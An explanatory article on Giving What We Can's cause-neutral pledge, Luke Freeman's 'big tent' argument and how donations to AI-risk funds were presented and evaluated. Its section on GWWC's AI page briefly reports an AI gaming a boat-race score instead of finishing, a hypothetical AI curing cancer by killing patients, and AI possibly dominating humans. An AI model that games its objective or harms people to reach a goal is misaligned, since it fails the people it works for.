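# Luke Freeman on giving across several causes, and the place of AI risk

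## The pledge and the choice of cause, up to 2020

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a nonprofit that encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, founded it in 2009 with Bernadette Young, then a doctor in training. It began with 23 members and had more than 11,000 by 2026. GWWC is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most. GWWC focuses on effective giving, which means using the same approach to choose where to donate.

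Luke Freeman led GWWC from 2020 to October 2024. During that time, GWWC recommended places to give in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, including AI risk, and let donors choose among the three. This approach depended on a change GWWC had made to its pledge in 2014.

People join GWWC by taking the 10% Pledge, formerly called the Giving What We Can Pledge. They publicly promise to give at least 10% of their income, for the rest of their lives or until they retire, to whichever organisations can "most effectively use it to improve the lives of others", in the wording of Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give*. The promise is not legally binding, and people who can no longer keep it can fill in a form to resign. Since late 2023, pledgers have also been able to add a percentage of their wealth, in which case they commit to giving whichever of the two amounts is larger that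 year. The pledge named a cause until the end of 2014, but the current wording names none.

### From global poverty to any cause

Kaufman (2023), in *GWWC Pledge History*, used the Internet Archive to trace changes to the pledge. In July 2011 members promised to fund organisations that fight poverty in developing countries. In the first half of 2014 GWWC loosened this to helping people in developing countries, "now and in the years to come". As Kaufman notes, the looser version covered charities that save lives without making anyone richer. It also covered work on risks to human survival, if the donor thought the benefit to people in developing countries was enough by itself to justify funding it.

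In October 2014 GWWC asked its supporters about removing the reference to the developing world from its pledge. Hutchinson (2014), in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, gave several reasons. Singer and MacAskill each had a book on effective altruism coming out, and GWWC wanted to offer newcomers one standard, demanding action so that the term would not be diluted. Having separate organisations for separate causes seemed to imply that people had to commit to one cause and exclude the rest. A member who came to think factory farming was the worse problem would also have had to leave, even while still giving 10% as carefully as before. GWWC considered having another organisation host a cause-neutral pledge, but that would have meant rebuilding its donation records and community from nothing. It also considered running two pledges side by side, but an earlier attempt at a second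 pledge had mostly confused people.

Hutchinson expected the new wording to matter mainly to donors who care about animals. It would change little for those who wanted to protect the future, because the pledge already covered future people and some members already gave to avert catastrophes. So the pledge could include donors worried about AI even when it was still about developing countries, though the argument for including them was rather roundabout.

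One of the best-supported replies objected that nearly all morally serious people accept the case for helping the desperately poor, while animal welfare and risks to human survival have much less common-sense appeal. It argued that GWWC was valuable as an intermediary between effective altruism and everyone else, and that the change would undermine its mission or leave poverty as a front kept up by insiders who thought other causes mattered more. Another commenter pointed out that many people promising to sign already gave to their preferred causes, so their joining would move little new money. Someone answered that a pledge would make them more likely to keep giving. Hutchinson reported that members who responded were split about evenly.

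Several non-members, however, wrote that the poverty wording was what kept them from signing. One gave to poverty charities and expected to continue, but did not want to promise to do so for life. A donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, started out in favour but became less sure after reading the objections, because GWWC's reputation as a poverty organisation seemed worth keeping.

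Kaufman dates GWWC's adoption of the new text to between 27 November 2014 and 7 January 2015. Membership passed 1,000 in 2015 and 5,000 in 2020, so the change did not stop people joining, but effective altruism as a whole was also growing, so these figures reveal little about the change's effect. The critics were more accurate about drift away from poverty. Hutchinson had said that GWWC would keep its focus on extreme poverty and continue to evaluate only poverty charities. In July 2016 MacAskill announced in *Some Organisational Changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* that GWWC would merge into its parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He listed among the merged body's aims more cause neutrality "rather than a focus on global poverty".

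### What cause neutrality does and does not imply

People in the movement use "cause-neutral" loosely for three different things. The first is a way of choosing. In *Giving What We Can is Cause Neutral*, Hutchinson (2016) called a person cause neutral if they decide whom to help by how much they can help, not by personal connection. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, gives the example of a donor who values everyone's welfare equally and thinks other work helps people more than dementia research does. That donor should not fund dementia research, even if a relative had the disease. The second is a rule about which donations count, as in a pledge that leaves the cause open. The third is an organisation's decision to recommend options in several causes to the public.

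Choosing a cause impartially does not require a pledge open to every cause or advice that covers several. Someone who compares all causes impartially might conclude that malaria prevention is best by a wide margin. That person could have signed the 2011 poverty pledge comfortably and, if they founded a charity adviser, would recommend only malaria charities. Stefan Schubert made the same point about the whole movement in a talk on cause neutrality, saying that effective altruists could all be cause neutral and all work on a single cause.

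In April 2016 GWWC described itself as fundamentally cause neutral and its pledge was open to any cause, but it recommended only poverty charities. A commenter under Hutchinson's post found this odd, since by that definition an organisation could care only about global health and still count as neutral. The commenter was right, and it is fair to complain that the word tells a donor so little. In *Why Poverty?*, Hutchinson (2016) gave three reasons for the choice: hardly anyone disputes that ending poverty is good, the evidence for the best poverty charities is strong, and GWWC ought to understand thoroughly whatever it recommends. These reasons are mostly about winning donors' trust, and they do not establish that a dollar does more against malaria than against a catastrophe.

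Someone who earns $50,000 a year owes $5,000 under the pledge. Because the wording is open, they may spend all of it on malaria nets, all of it on AI safety research (work on making advanced AI systems safe), or $3,000 on one and $2,000 on the other. GWWC does not ask for a minimum in any cause or require the money to go to a charity on its list.

How sure the pledger has to be is less clear. Hutchinson wrote in 2014 that members must believe their charity to be the most effective one. The later explainer *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge* requires only good reason to think an organisation highly effective. Splitting donations needs some justification, such as real doubt about which option is better, only on the stricter reading. According to Hear This Idea's *Luke Freeman on Giving What We Can and Community Building* (2020), Freeman also split his donations,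 between charities with a large body of evidence and riskier bets with a bigger possible payoff.

### The three causes, and why anyone would back more than one

Global health work includes preventing malaria and treating parasitic disease in poor countries. It is attractive because researchers can test whether a programme works and estimate what it costs to save a life.

Animal welfare here mostly means the treatment of animals on factory farms. Billions of chickens live in very bad conditions on these farms, and campaigns aimed at companies can improve them cheaply.

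Global catastrophic risk is the risk of a worldwide disaster, such as one caused by advanced AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Some donors include AI because they think it could end humanity. As Ezra Klein put it in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, anyone who gives moral weight to all the people who might live later will value even a slightly better chance that those people will exist.

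The last of these arguments is close to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Giving What We Can lists among its mistakes a front page stating that it had "found" four high-impact cause areas, which wrongly implied that it had chosen them through its own research.

Working out what the $5,000 could achieve shows why the causes are hard to compare. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) put the cost of preventing the loss of one year of human life at about $100, through the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets. Karnofsky, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, also estimated that campaigns against cages spared over 200 hens per dollar. The pledger could therefore save about 50 years of human life or spare a million hens. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, the total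 benefit is equivalent to 500,000 hen-years, ten thousand times the human figure. Even if a human year is worth 100 times a hen's, the campaigns do 100 times as much good. But if hens do not suffer in any way that matters, giving the $5,000 to the campaigns achieves nothing. Karnofsky offers no such figure for catastrophic risk, where quantifying is "much more fraught".

Further study of nets or cages would not settle this, because the answer depends on what Karnofsky calls a worldview, a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts and values that favours one kind of giving. There is a simple case for putting everything behind the worldview that seems to offer the most expected good, even if it is not the most likely to be true. If one worldview would make a donation 10,000 times as valuable, even a 1% chance that it is right would outweigh the rest.

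Open Philanthropy chose worldview diversification instead, putting substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. Its main reason was diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in a field like AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. At that rate, if a given sum yields 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the others, spending ten such sums on the best yields 10 units, while spending one on each yields 14. As Karnofsky says, this argument fails if one worldview's options are better by orders of magnitude. He also argues from fairness that if people with different values had bargained before knowing who would become rich, they might have agreed that whoever did would fund everyone's causes up to the point where returns fall off.

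The argument from diminishing returns also fails for a pledger with $5,000, which is too little to produce them in any field. Karnofsky had tens of millions of dollars a year in mind. An individual who has a best guess about which cause to support, and does not mind the risk of achieving nothing, can reasonably give the whole sum to that cause.

Two other parts of Karnofsky's argument do carry over. Karnofsky wanted to stay able to change course, as he had on AI. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists the risks from advanced AI first. This gives a pledger a reason not to promise forty years of donations to one cause, but no reason to divide this year's donation. Karnofsky also observed that a funder working only on its best guess is useful mainly to donors who share that guess. This is the strongest of these arguments for GWWC offering several causes, because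 it advises thousands of donors who disagree about animals and about future people.

### Evaluators, and the end of GWWC's own research

Few donors can judge charities for themselves, even within one cause. The relevant measure is marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar does. Hear This Idea's account of Freeman's own giving breaks this into a product of three factors, taken from the economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson: lives saved per unit of a charity's activity, activity per dollar of its budget, and budget per dollar donated. If any factor is zero, so is the product. The second factor is zero if the charity, however good, already has all the money it can use. The third is zero if a large donor tops the charity up to a fixed level, and so gives less whenever others give more.

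Evaluators do this work on donors' behalf. GWWC uses the word both for organisations that recommend charities, such as GiveWell in global health and Animal Charity Evaluators, and for funds that collect donations and make grants. In its answer to *Why did you decide to more deeply investigate the third-party evaluators you use?*, GWWC says that the evaluators it relied on before 2023 tended to look for programmes that make a difference, at low cost, with evidence behind them. Where evidence is impractical to obtain, as GWWC says it is for catastrophic risk, expert reasoning takes its place. Donors to AI safety therefore rely far more on the evaluator's judgement than donors to malaria nets do.

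For some years Giving What We Can (GWWC) assessed poverty charities directly, though it drew much of its material from GiveWell. GWWC says it ended that research in July 2016, the month of the merger. MacAskill explained that two overlapping lists of charities had confused people and that repeating GiveWell's work added little, so GWWC would recommend GiveWell's top charities instead. It might also point readers to charities in other causes, with a warning that nobody had examined them as closely.

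By its own account, CEA gave GWWC relatively little staff time after the merger. Julia Wise, the person mainly responsible for it from 2017, already had a full-time job looking after the effective altruism community. In 2017 the pledge form stopped working for two weeks. In *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session, Freeman described GWWC as "essentially on ice from 2017-2020" and said that most of its relationships with donors lapsed or moved elsewhere.

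In 2020 CEA appointed Freeman to lead GWWC, grow the pledge and move the organisation back towards running itself. In their announcement to members, Julia Wise and Freeman wrote that Freeman had spent 15 years in marketing and technology jobs, most recently leading Positly, a start-up that finds participants for social science studies. Freeman had also volunteered to help run Effective Altruism Australia, its conference and the Sydney group, and had been a GWWC pledger since 2016.

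## Freeman's case for several causes, and how AI risk was put to donors, 2020 to 2023

In May 2022 Freeman published *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)* on the EA Forum. He used "big tent" to mean a movement that welcomes a broad range of views, a definition he added after several commenters took the phrase to mean a large or fast-growing movement.

### The "big tent" post

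Freeman's argument starts with timing. MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, was due out that August, and Freeman expected it to attract many people who had never heard of longtermism or effective altruism. He thought they would wonder who the people involved were, whether to trust them and what they themselves could do, and that the impression they formed would be hard to change.

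Effective altruism could present itself as a movement committed to fixed conclusions about the world, or as a group of people committed to using reason and evidence to do the most good. Freeman granted that a group with fixed conclusions is easier to coordinate, but it is also easier to dismiss as a bunch of nerds who have read too many philosophy papers. A group that shares only the question of how to do the most good would be bigger and harder to organise, because its members would approach the problem differently. Freeman still preferred this kind of group, partly because "we're going to be wrong about a lot of things" and people with other views would help.

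Freeman argued that the movement should present itself as a question and show newcomers how varied its answers are. He thought this mattered most at its "shop fronts", the places where people first turn up, including GWWC. A new pledger who had started helping to run a local group had recently come away from a conference "discouraged and embarrassed" about not earning enough and not planning to change career.

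Freeman wrote that the GWWC team was steering first-time donors towards larger organisations with an understandable mission and a strong track record, and leaving foundations to make small, speculative grants. The team was also offering these donors easier decisions, such as "I want to help people now" or "I want to help future generations".

Freeman brings up AI in the post by describing a student who tells their parents about an AI policy fellowship that an effective altruism group had suggested. The parents look up effective altruism and are so thrilled that they end up donating. Freeman had also heard from people whose families looked into it and became worried. Freeman argued that even someone who wants to reach only a few highly skilled people should not let the movement look too weird to those people's families.

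This gives people who care mainly about AI a reason to want other causes on display, even if they think those causes do much less good. But the argument depends on a prediction about how outsiders react, which Freeman supported with anecdotes. One commenter, Jamie Harris, liked the writing but saw no evidence that should change how organisers behave.

### Objections and replies

The most popular objection came from Thomas Kwa, in a comment under Freeman's post. Kwa wrote that the movement had few people who could do outreach, so spending time on less committed newcomers would leave less for AI safety courses at top universities and for workshops that help people change career. Kwa was also uneasy about Freeman's advice to celebrate every good action, because praise out of proportion to the good done feels fake and misleads people about what is worth doing. When someone else estimated that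 giving blood was worth about 1/200 of a year of healthy life, Kwa replied that a donor could buy the same benefit through the Against Malaria Foundation for 50 cents.

Freeman answered that big tent "doesn't mean actively increasing reach", but showing the diversity the movement already had and taking care not to put people off where newcomers first encounter it. Freeman agreed that someone who asks about volunteering at an animal shelter should hear that better options probably exist, and objected only to shunning people who choose something suboptimal.

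Kwa said this cleared up a lot, and edited the original comment to say that its section on the big tent did not centrally address Freeman's point. Kwa also softened a complaint that the recommendations were "applause lights", phrases that are easy to cheer and hard to act on, because the term implied they were empty. Kwa maintained the objection about the resources the proposals would take, which Freeman never estimated. For GWWC, though, this objection is fairly weak, since listing three causes on a donation site takes little of anyone's time.

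The commenter who said the post ran separate things together was Max Dalton, then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Dalton listed several questions that Freeman had treated as one:

- whether the movement stands for conclusions or for a way of reasoning
- how large it should be and how fast it should grow
- how welcoming it should be
- how hard it should press people to act
- how much effort it should put into explaining itself to outsiders

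The mix-up mattered because Freeman had assumed that a movement built around a question would be the bigger one, while Dalton thought it would be smaller. In Dalton's view, careful reasoning is hard to spread, so a movement that depends on it should grow cautiously, perhaps by 30% a year.

Freeman conceded that an AI safety movement or an animal welfare movement could well grow faster than effective altruism. But he argued that effective altruism is presented as a question, so newcomers who find a fixed set of answers will feel tricked. Some will leave and some will become opponents, while those who stay will tend to think alike. He expressed the movement's impact as its size times its quality, counting allies in both, minus whatever its enemies undo. Dalton eventually wrote "maybe I agree with your core thesis!", though they still disagreed, mainly about pace and how narrowly to select the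 core members.

Dalton also said that a community of donors who simply follow evaluators' advice could grow by more than 200% a year, and hoped GWWC would become one. But Dalton thought getting many people to support agreed actions basically does not work in a field like AI safety, where researchers have not yet settled on a basic approach.

Philosophers had already argued about a big tent in a different sense. Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, used the term for a movement whose members give in whatever way best promotes their own values. In one of Berg's examples, Chuck lives in a rich town with good health care and funds his sister's organisation, which is trying to improve that care slightly. If a donor's values are enough to justify a gift, the movement has no grounds to criticise Chuck.

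Freeman's tent is narrower than that. Its members are all trying to do the most good for everyone but disagree about how, and someone who thinks future generations matter most is making a claim that others can dispute. Berg's objection is stronger against the wording GWWC offered donors. "I want to help future generations" expresses a preference, and a donor can choose it without considering whether it does more good than the alternative.

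### What Freeman said in 2023

In June 2023 Freeman took questions on the EA Forum. Asked about disagreements with other leaders in the movement, Freeman cited how much their organisations had neglected or dismissed giving, sometimes being averse even to mentioning it. Freeman added that many were changing their attitude now that they were short of money.

Freeman accepted some of their reasons. He agreed that people should not turn down a job that suits them and does a lot of good just because they think an ordinary pledge does more. He also agreed that most of the money comes from a few large donors. At GWWC, fewer than 1% of donors gave about half of all recorded donations. And he accepted that longtermist giving is riskier and harder to evaluate, which makes it harder to recommend anything good to donors, even though his organisation was offering AI safety alongside malaria nets.

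Covering several causes also made it harder for GWWC to pay its own staff. It needed to raise about £2.4 million by December, and Freeman explained that because GWWC was "explicitly worldview diverse", many funders discounted results outside their own worldview. For example, if GWWC moved $9 to charity for every dollar it spent, split equally among three causes, a funder who cared only about catastrophic risk would count $3. GWWC's largest funder at the time, the global health and wellbeing part of Open Philanthropy's community-building programme, would not cover more than half the budget.

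Freeman's own giving had begun mostly with global health and later included some animal welfare. For about six years, the vast majority had gone to organisations that promote effective altruism and effective giving, mainly Effective Altruism Australia and GWWC itself. These donations often covered dull expenses, like audits and legal fees, that nobody else wanted to fund. Freeman found it satisfying that a donation to such a group could raise several times as much for other charities. Freeman also made smaller regular gifts to groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation. None of the recipients Freeman named works mainly on AI.

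Someone who gives to GWWC supports all three causes at once, in whatever proportions its donors choose, so this is not evidence of a view on AI. Freeman did not rank AI risk against other causes in the 2022 post or its comments, or in the 2023 session, where nobody asked for a ranking.

Michael Townsend, a GWWC researcher, was more open about a personal view. Townsend would probably have given everything to the Risks and Resilience Fund, GWWC's fund for reducing catastrophic risks. But only two people directly decided GWWC's recommendations, and they were reluctant to let their own worldviews settle such contested questions for everyone else.

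### GWWC's page on AI

Giving What We Can's December 2021 web page *Beneficial artificial intelligence* explained to donors why AI was on the list. Townsend wrote it, and Freeman was one of five reviewers.

Townsend starts with AI systems that went wrong in ordinary ways. One was meant to win a boat race in a video game, but learned to hit the same target over and over because that scored more points, and never crossed the finish line. A tool Amazon built to screen job applications marked down CVs that contained the word "women's".

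The page then discusses AI as intelligent as humans, which most surveyed experts thought was more likely than not to be developed this century. Humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and a more intelligent AI might one day dominate people in the same way. No one knows how to specify exactly what an AI should do. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer kills the patients, because that is the simplest way to get rid of the cancer cells.

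The case for donating was that few people were funding work on AI risk. Spending on AI safety research was under $2 million in 2014. By 2019 donors provided roughly $40 million to reduce risks from AI, which GWWC still considered far too little for a problem of this size. It recommended the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research institute, for technical work, and the Centre for the Governance of AI for policy.

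The page includes many caveats. Giving What We Can acknowledged a history of false predictions about AI, and noted that some experts gave inconsistent answers when a survey question was reworded. It said it was too early to say whether the problems could be solved at all, and that AI organisations could usefully spend less additional money than those in its other priority causes. Global health had "more certain and tested solutions", and donors might prefer it depending on their worldview.

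The doubt that matters most to a donor appeared in separate notes linked from GWWC's main page. In *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"* (2021), Townsend wrote that the most uncertain part of the whole page was whether extra donations to the two recommended organisations would reduce the risk. The organisations might be short of skilled people rather than money. GWWC wrote on the main page that there was still room for additional funding to make a difference.

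### The Longtermism Fund

GWWC and Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, launched the Longtermism Fund on 11 August 2022, five days before MacAskill's book came out in the United States. GWWC had come up with the idea and handled the publicity, and it asked Longview to choose the grants. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) expected the book to make longtermism much more mainstream and wanted to give its readers something to do. GWWC's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022) presented the fund and the book together.

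The fund was for work that reduces catastrophic risks or promotes longtermist ideas. It would favour organisations with a case that most interested donors could understand, or ones that gain from having many small supporters. People in the movement call the first condition legibility. It set the new fund apart from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly made small and medium grants to individuals and young organisations and deliberately did not try to make them understandable to the public. Townsend and colleagues thought the LTFF excellent for donors who already knew the field well.

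Nuño Sempere, a commenter, suspected that the best opportunities would not pass the legibility test. Another commenter answered that skilled grantmakers could refer a promising but obscure project to a different funder. Townsend agreed that some of the LTFF's small grants might well be more cost-effective than the new fund's typical grant. Still, a quick look through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, another large funder, suggested that plenty of longtermist work was legible enough.

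So donors may have been accepting somewhat less good per dollar in return for grants they could follow. That can be a sensible trade if they would otherwise not give to this cause at all. By December 2022 the fund had raised over $175,000 from 295 donors, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022). By the following August it had raised over $750,000 from 598 donors (*Longtermism Fund*, 2023). These are respectable figures for a first year, though at the launch GWWC and Longview had hoped the fund might one day follow the path of GiveWell, which had over 100,000 donors.

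### How much of the money went to AI

AI was the largest part of what donors were paying for, but neither the fund's name nor the choice between helping people now and helping future generations mentioned it.

| Grants | Total | For work on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $175,000 | $70,000 | 40% |
| August 2023 | $562,000 | $330,000 | 59% |
| 2024 | about $1.29 million | at least $733,000 | at least 57% |

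In the first round, CHAI received the $70,000, and the rest went to work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and longtermist research in general. Giving What We Can explained that the fund supported several causes because even expert grantmakers were unsure which risk the next dollar would do most to reduce. It also meant the amounts to show roughly how the fund might divide its money in future.

In the second round, Giving What We Can reported $220,000 for ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests whether new AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Another $110,000 went to researchers at Harvard who study how AI systems work internally.

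Longview's report on the EA Forum lists $733,000 in 2024 for six European civil society groups working on the EU's AI Act. AI's true share that year was probably higher than the table shows, because two more grants of $150,000 each went to groups that place technical experts in government or advise on both biosecurity and AI.

GWWC named every recipient and amount in its reports, and at the launch it listed misaligned AI first among the risks. But a donor who read only the name could easily have missed that more than half of the gift would go to AI.

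### Whether small donations displaced large ones

Suppose Open Philanthropy plans to give an AI safety group $500,000. If the Longtermism Fund gives the group $1,000, and Open Philanthropy therefore gives $499,000, the group still receives $500,000. Open Philanthropy has $1,000 left to spend on its next choice, so the small donor has in effect funded that next choice.

Freeman had mentioned the problem in a footnote to the 2022 post. He wrote that gifts to GWWC's more legible options were often interchangeable with large donors' money, and that this was okay for reasons he would give in later posts. Townsend and colleagues gave a fuller answer. They expected gifts to displace large donors' money in many cases and thought this was good, because it freed that money for other work on the same risks. With more money overall, funders could also support projects they were turning down; the Future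 Fund had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round. But they warned donors who did not share the values of Longview and Open Philanthropy that they might not want to give.

In another comment, Townsend was enthusiastic about the idea that a small donation could do as much good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar. That is a good answer for donors who trust Open Philanthropy's judgement, but it fits badly with the reason for creating the fund, which was to give donors grants they could understand. With displacement, their money might in effect pay for a different grant that they never hear about and might not understand. Townsend's search of the databases showed that large funders were already supporting a lot of the legible work, which adds to the difficulty.

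Some of the fund's grants did fill funding gaps. Money became scarcer after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022. When ARC Evals received its grant in 2023, it still needed millions of dollars for the next 18 months. Longview chose a project on biological weapons because it was probably the most promising work that the project's host organisation had no other money for.

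The European grants of 2024 make the best case for small donors. Longview explained on Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page that groups helping to draft rules for AI companies need varied sources of money to stay credibly independent. But Townsend (2023) found in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that the fund often supported projects that someone else would have paid for. As of April 2024, Giving What We Can was still telling donors that major funders would often give less in response to their donations.

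### From longtermism to catastrophic risk

In November 2023 GWWC stopped handling the fund's publicity, so that it could judge Longview's grants more independently. Longview took full control and the fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, the name it kept until it closed in 2026. Townsend noted that its grantmaking had not materially changed. GWWC had also renamed its own cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks".

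Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, saw these changes as part of a wider move away from the word "longtermism" and guessed that almost all of it was due to worries about public relations. Barnes thought it somewhat deceptive to persuade people to give for one reason while holding another. The term "catastrophic risk" also blurs a distinction that matters to longtermists, who consider a disaster that kills everyone far worse than one that kills 99% of people and leaves survivors who recover.

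Townsend, replying to Barnes, found the general move away from longtermism disappointing but denied that GWWC had renamed its cause area for the sake of its image. GWWC wanted a name that covered both donors who want to prevent catastrophes to protect future generations and donors who think a catastrophe is likely enough in the next few decades to threaten people alive now. Townsend did not say why the fund itself had needed a new name.

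The explanation is convincing, at least for GWWC's own label, because the earlier wording could mislead donors. Someone who feared that AI might kill people within twenty years, when asked to choose between helping people now and helping future generations, could reasonably have chosen people now and ended up funding malaria nets. One of the people who answered Barnes works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist.

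It is less clear that avoiding the word "AI" made the cause more appealing. In one of the surveys in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, people liked "AI safety" about as much as "global catastrophic risk reduction", and liked both more than "effective altruism" or "effective giving". By 2026, Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity* opened with the words "Unsafe AI", followed by engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

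## The 2023 evaluations and the two recommended AI-risk funds

Giving What We Can (GWWC) later explained that before 2023 it had chosen evaluators mainly by their reputation and by whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors. It had picked Longview to run the Longtermism Fund in much the same way. GWWC's "top rated" label could rest on very little evidence. The charity Suvita received it because a fund at Founders Pledge, another evaluator, had granted Suvita $50,000, and the page GWWC linked to had one paragraph about it.

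Other fundraisers had the same problem. According to Giving What We Can's *Evaluating the evaluators*, which announced the new research in late 2022, more than 25 organisations and projects raised money for effective charities without doing any research of their own. They relied mainly on GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) and Founders Pledge, and nobody independent was checking whether those three did good work.

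Sjir Hoeijmakers, Michael Townsend and Alana HF of GWWC's research team wrote the 2023 evaluation reports while Freeman led the organisation. Townsend was the main author for the two reports on catastrophic-risk funds.

### How the team chose and checked evaluators

*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* explains that Giving What We Can (GWWC) picked six evaluators, two for each cause, so that it could compare them where feasible. To choose them, GWWC surveyed 16 effective giving organisations, looked at where its donors already gave, and favoured evaluators whose advice it had followed before. In catastrophic risk, Hoeijmakers said, GWWC chose the LTFF first because GWWC's donors were giving the most to it. It chose Longview partly because six of the 16 organisations said they would consider relying on Longview after a good review. GWWC did not evaluate Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk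 fund that year, and still had not done so after its 2024 round.

The team started from a long list of questions, such as whether the evaluator had a clear standard for recommending something, how often it seriously investigated a charity and then turned it down, and whether it checked what its past grants had achieved. After asking for documents, the team narrowed the list to the few questions that would settle its decision. For EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, one of these was whether the fund's scoring of applications tracked marginal cost-effectiveness. The team showed the questions to each evaluator, sometimes changed them in response, and then investigated until it felt it could justify a decision.

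Each evaluation took about 10 researcher-days, or two people working for a week. Planning, internal discussion and correspondence took up much of that.

| Cause | Candidate | GWWC's decision in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | GiveWell | Rely on its recommendations |
| Global health | Happier Lives Institute | Stop before finishing the evaluation |
| Animal welfare | EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund | Recommend |
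| Animal welfare | ACE | Do not rely on it, but recommend The Humane League's corporate campaigns |
| Catastrophic risk | EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Recommend |
| Catastrophic risk | Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) | Recommend |

GiveWell did best. The team checked GiveWell's calculations and found mostly minor problems, but was struck by how much depended on subjective judgements, such as how to weigh saving a life against improving one. ACE fell short because its charity evaluations did not pay enough attention to the effect of additional donations.

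### The report on Longview's fund

The team read Longview's questionnaires for grantees, its internal guide to making grants and an annotated list of its advisers. It saw almost the full internal case for several of the ECF's grants, but only what Longview had told donors for the rest. It also read some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations. These mattered because a gift to the ECF often frees up money that Longview then directs elsewhere.

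Townsend describes one ECF grant that the team checked in some depth. Another funder had referred it to Longview, which consulted two independent advisers, checked references for the people involved and made some of the money conditional on first-year results. The team looked for flaws in the reasoning and found none that were significant. But it did not know the grant's technical field, so it could confirm only that the argument was coherent. It had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

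An older Longview grant, made outside the ECF, provides firmer evidence. The team knew the grantee and could look up what had happened since. Longview had forecast the grantee's performance on key measures, and the grantee had matched or beaten the forecasts. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single grant.

Other grants were less well supported. For at least one, Longview barely discussed how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. It ranked its options informally and funded the top ones, without requiring a fixed minimum score. The team came to accept this approach as reasonable for a funder that makes few grants.

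Two gaps in the evidence seem more serious. The team saw only one case where Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it, so it learned little about how Longview decides against grants. It also had not directly checked any detailed examples of Longview coordinating with other funders, though it had plenty of indirect evidence that this happened. The value of a donation that displaces another funder's money depends on that coordination.

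### The report on the Long-Term Future Fund

The team recommended the LTFF because it attracted strong applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them and could use a lot more money. Its main weaknesses were slow replies and thin written reasoning for its grants, which the team wanted it to expand and improve. The team blamed both problems mostly on applications growing faster than the fund's capacity to assess them.

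Figures from inside the fund support this. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written by someone who had worked on it, reports that the fund went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, while the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days. A few people had waited a very long time. The writer had no particular reason to think the fund was choosing worse grants.

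The thin reasoning is a bigger problem for donors than the slow replies, which mostly affect applicants. Results are so hard to measure here that a fund's written reasons are most of what an outsider can check. In a comment on the Giving What We Can post announcing the evaluation results, Vasco Grilo pointed out that the LTFF published its reasons for only a tiny minority of grants.

### Two different funds and an even split

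The LTFF made more grants for AI than the ECF. It gave one person $6,000 to spend a month reviewing research on how AI models learn from examples in their prompts, and another person $62,150 to test a method for supervising AI systems through debate. The ECF made fewer, larger grants, generally to organisations. For example, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 grants report* (2023) lists $52,000 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to study how to keep conflicts from escalating to nuclear war.

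A gift to the LTFF was more likely to pay for something nobody else would fund. The ECF had better processes, but Townsend did not conclude from this that it made better grants. The team found "no clear, justifiable reasons" to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar. Experts on these risks often disagree about whether a given grant helps or does harm, and much of the work is too new to have a track record. After studying both funds, Townsend dropped the 2022 suspicion that some of the LTFF's small grants were better value.

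GWWC used these results to set up a fund for each cause. Hoeijmakers, Townsend and Alana HF announced the funds on 27 November 2023 in *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds*. Donors had often been unsure how to choose between recommended funds working on the same cause, and now they could pick one default fund and leave the rest to the research team. One commenter asked why this was needed when EA Funds already ran a fund for each cause. Hoeijmakers answered that EA Funds mostly considered only applicants, whereas GWWC could follow any evaluator it had vetted.

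The default for catastrophic risk was the Risks and Resilience Fund, which divided its money equally between the two recommended funds, the LTFF and the ECF. According to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, the fund split $111,248 and £15,807 this way in its first round, in early 2024. The LTFF's $500 share of a $1,000 donation would have covered a twelfth of that $6,000 literature review.

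The team split the money evenly because it could not tell which fund was better, not because it judged them equally good. Donors who thought AI was by far the worst of these risks had a reason to give directly to the LTFF instead of using the default.

### GWWC's conflicts of interest

GWWC had proposed Longview's fund and was still promoting it when the evaluation began. It decided to stop handling the fund's publicity only partway through the evaluation.

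In almost every internal file the team could read, Longview had considered the case against the grant. The public reports, which GWWC had written, left this out. Townsend accepted that GWWC was largely responsible for this, and thought that what the LTFF published was more even-handed, though there was less of it.

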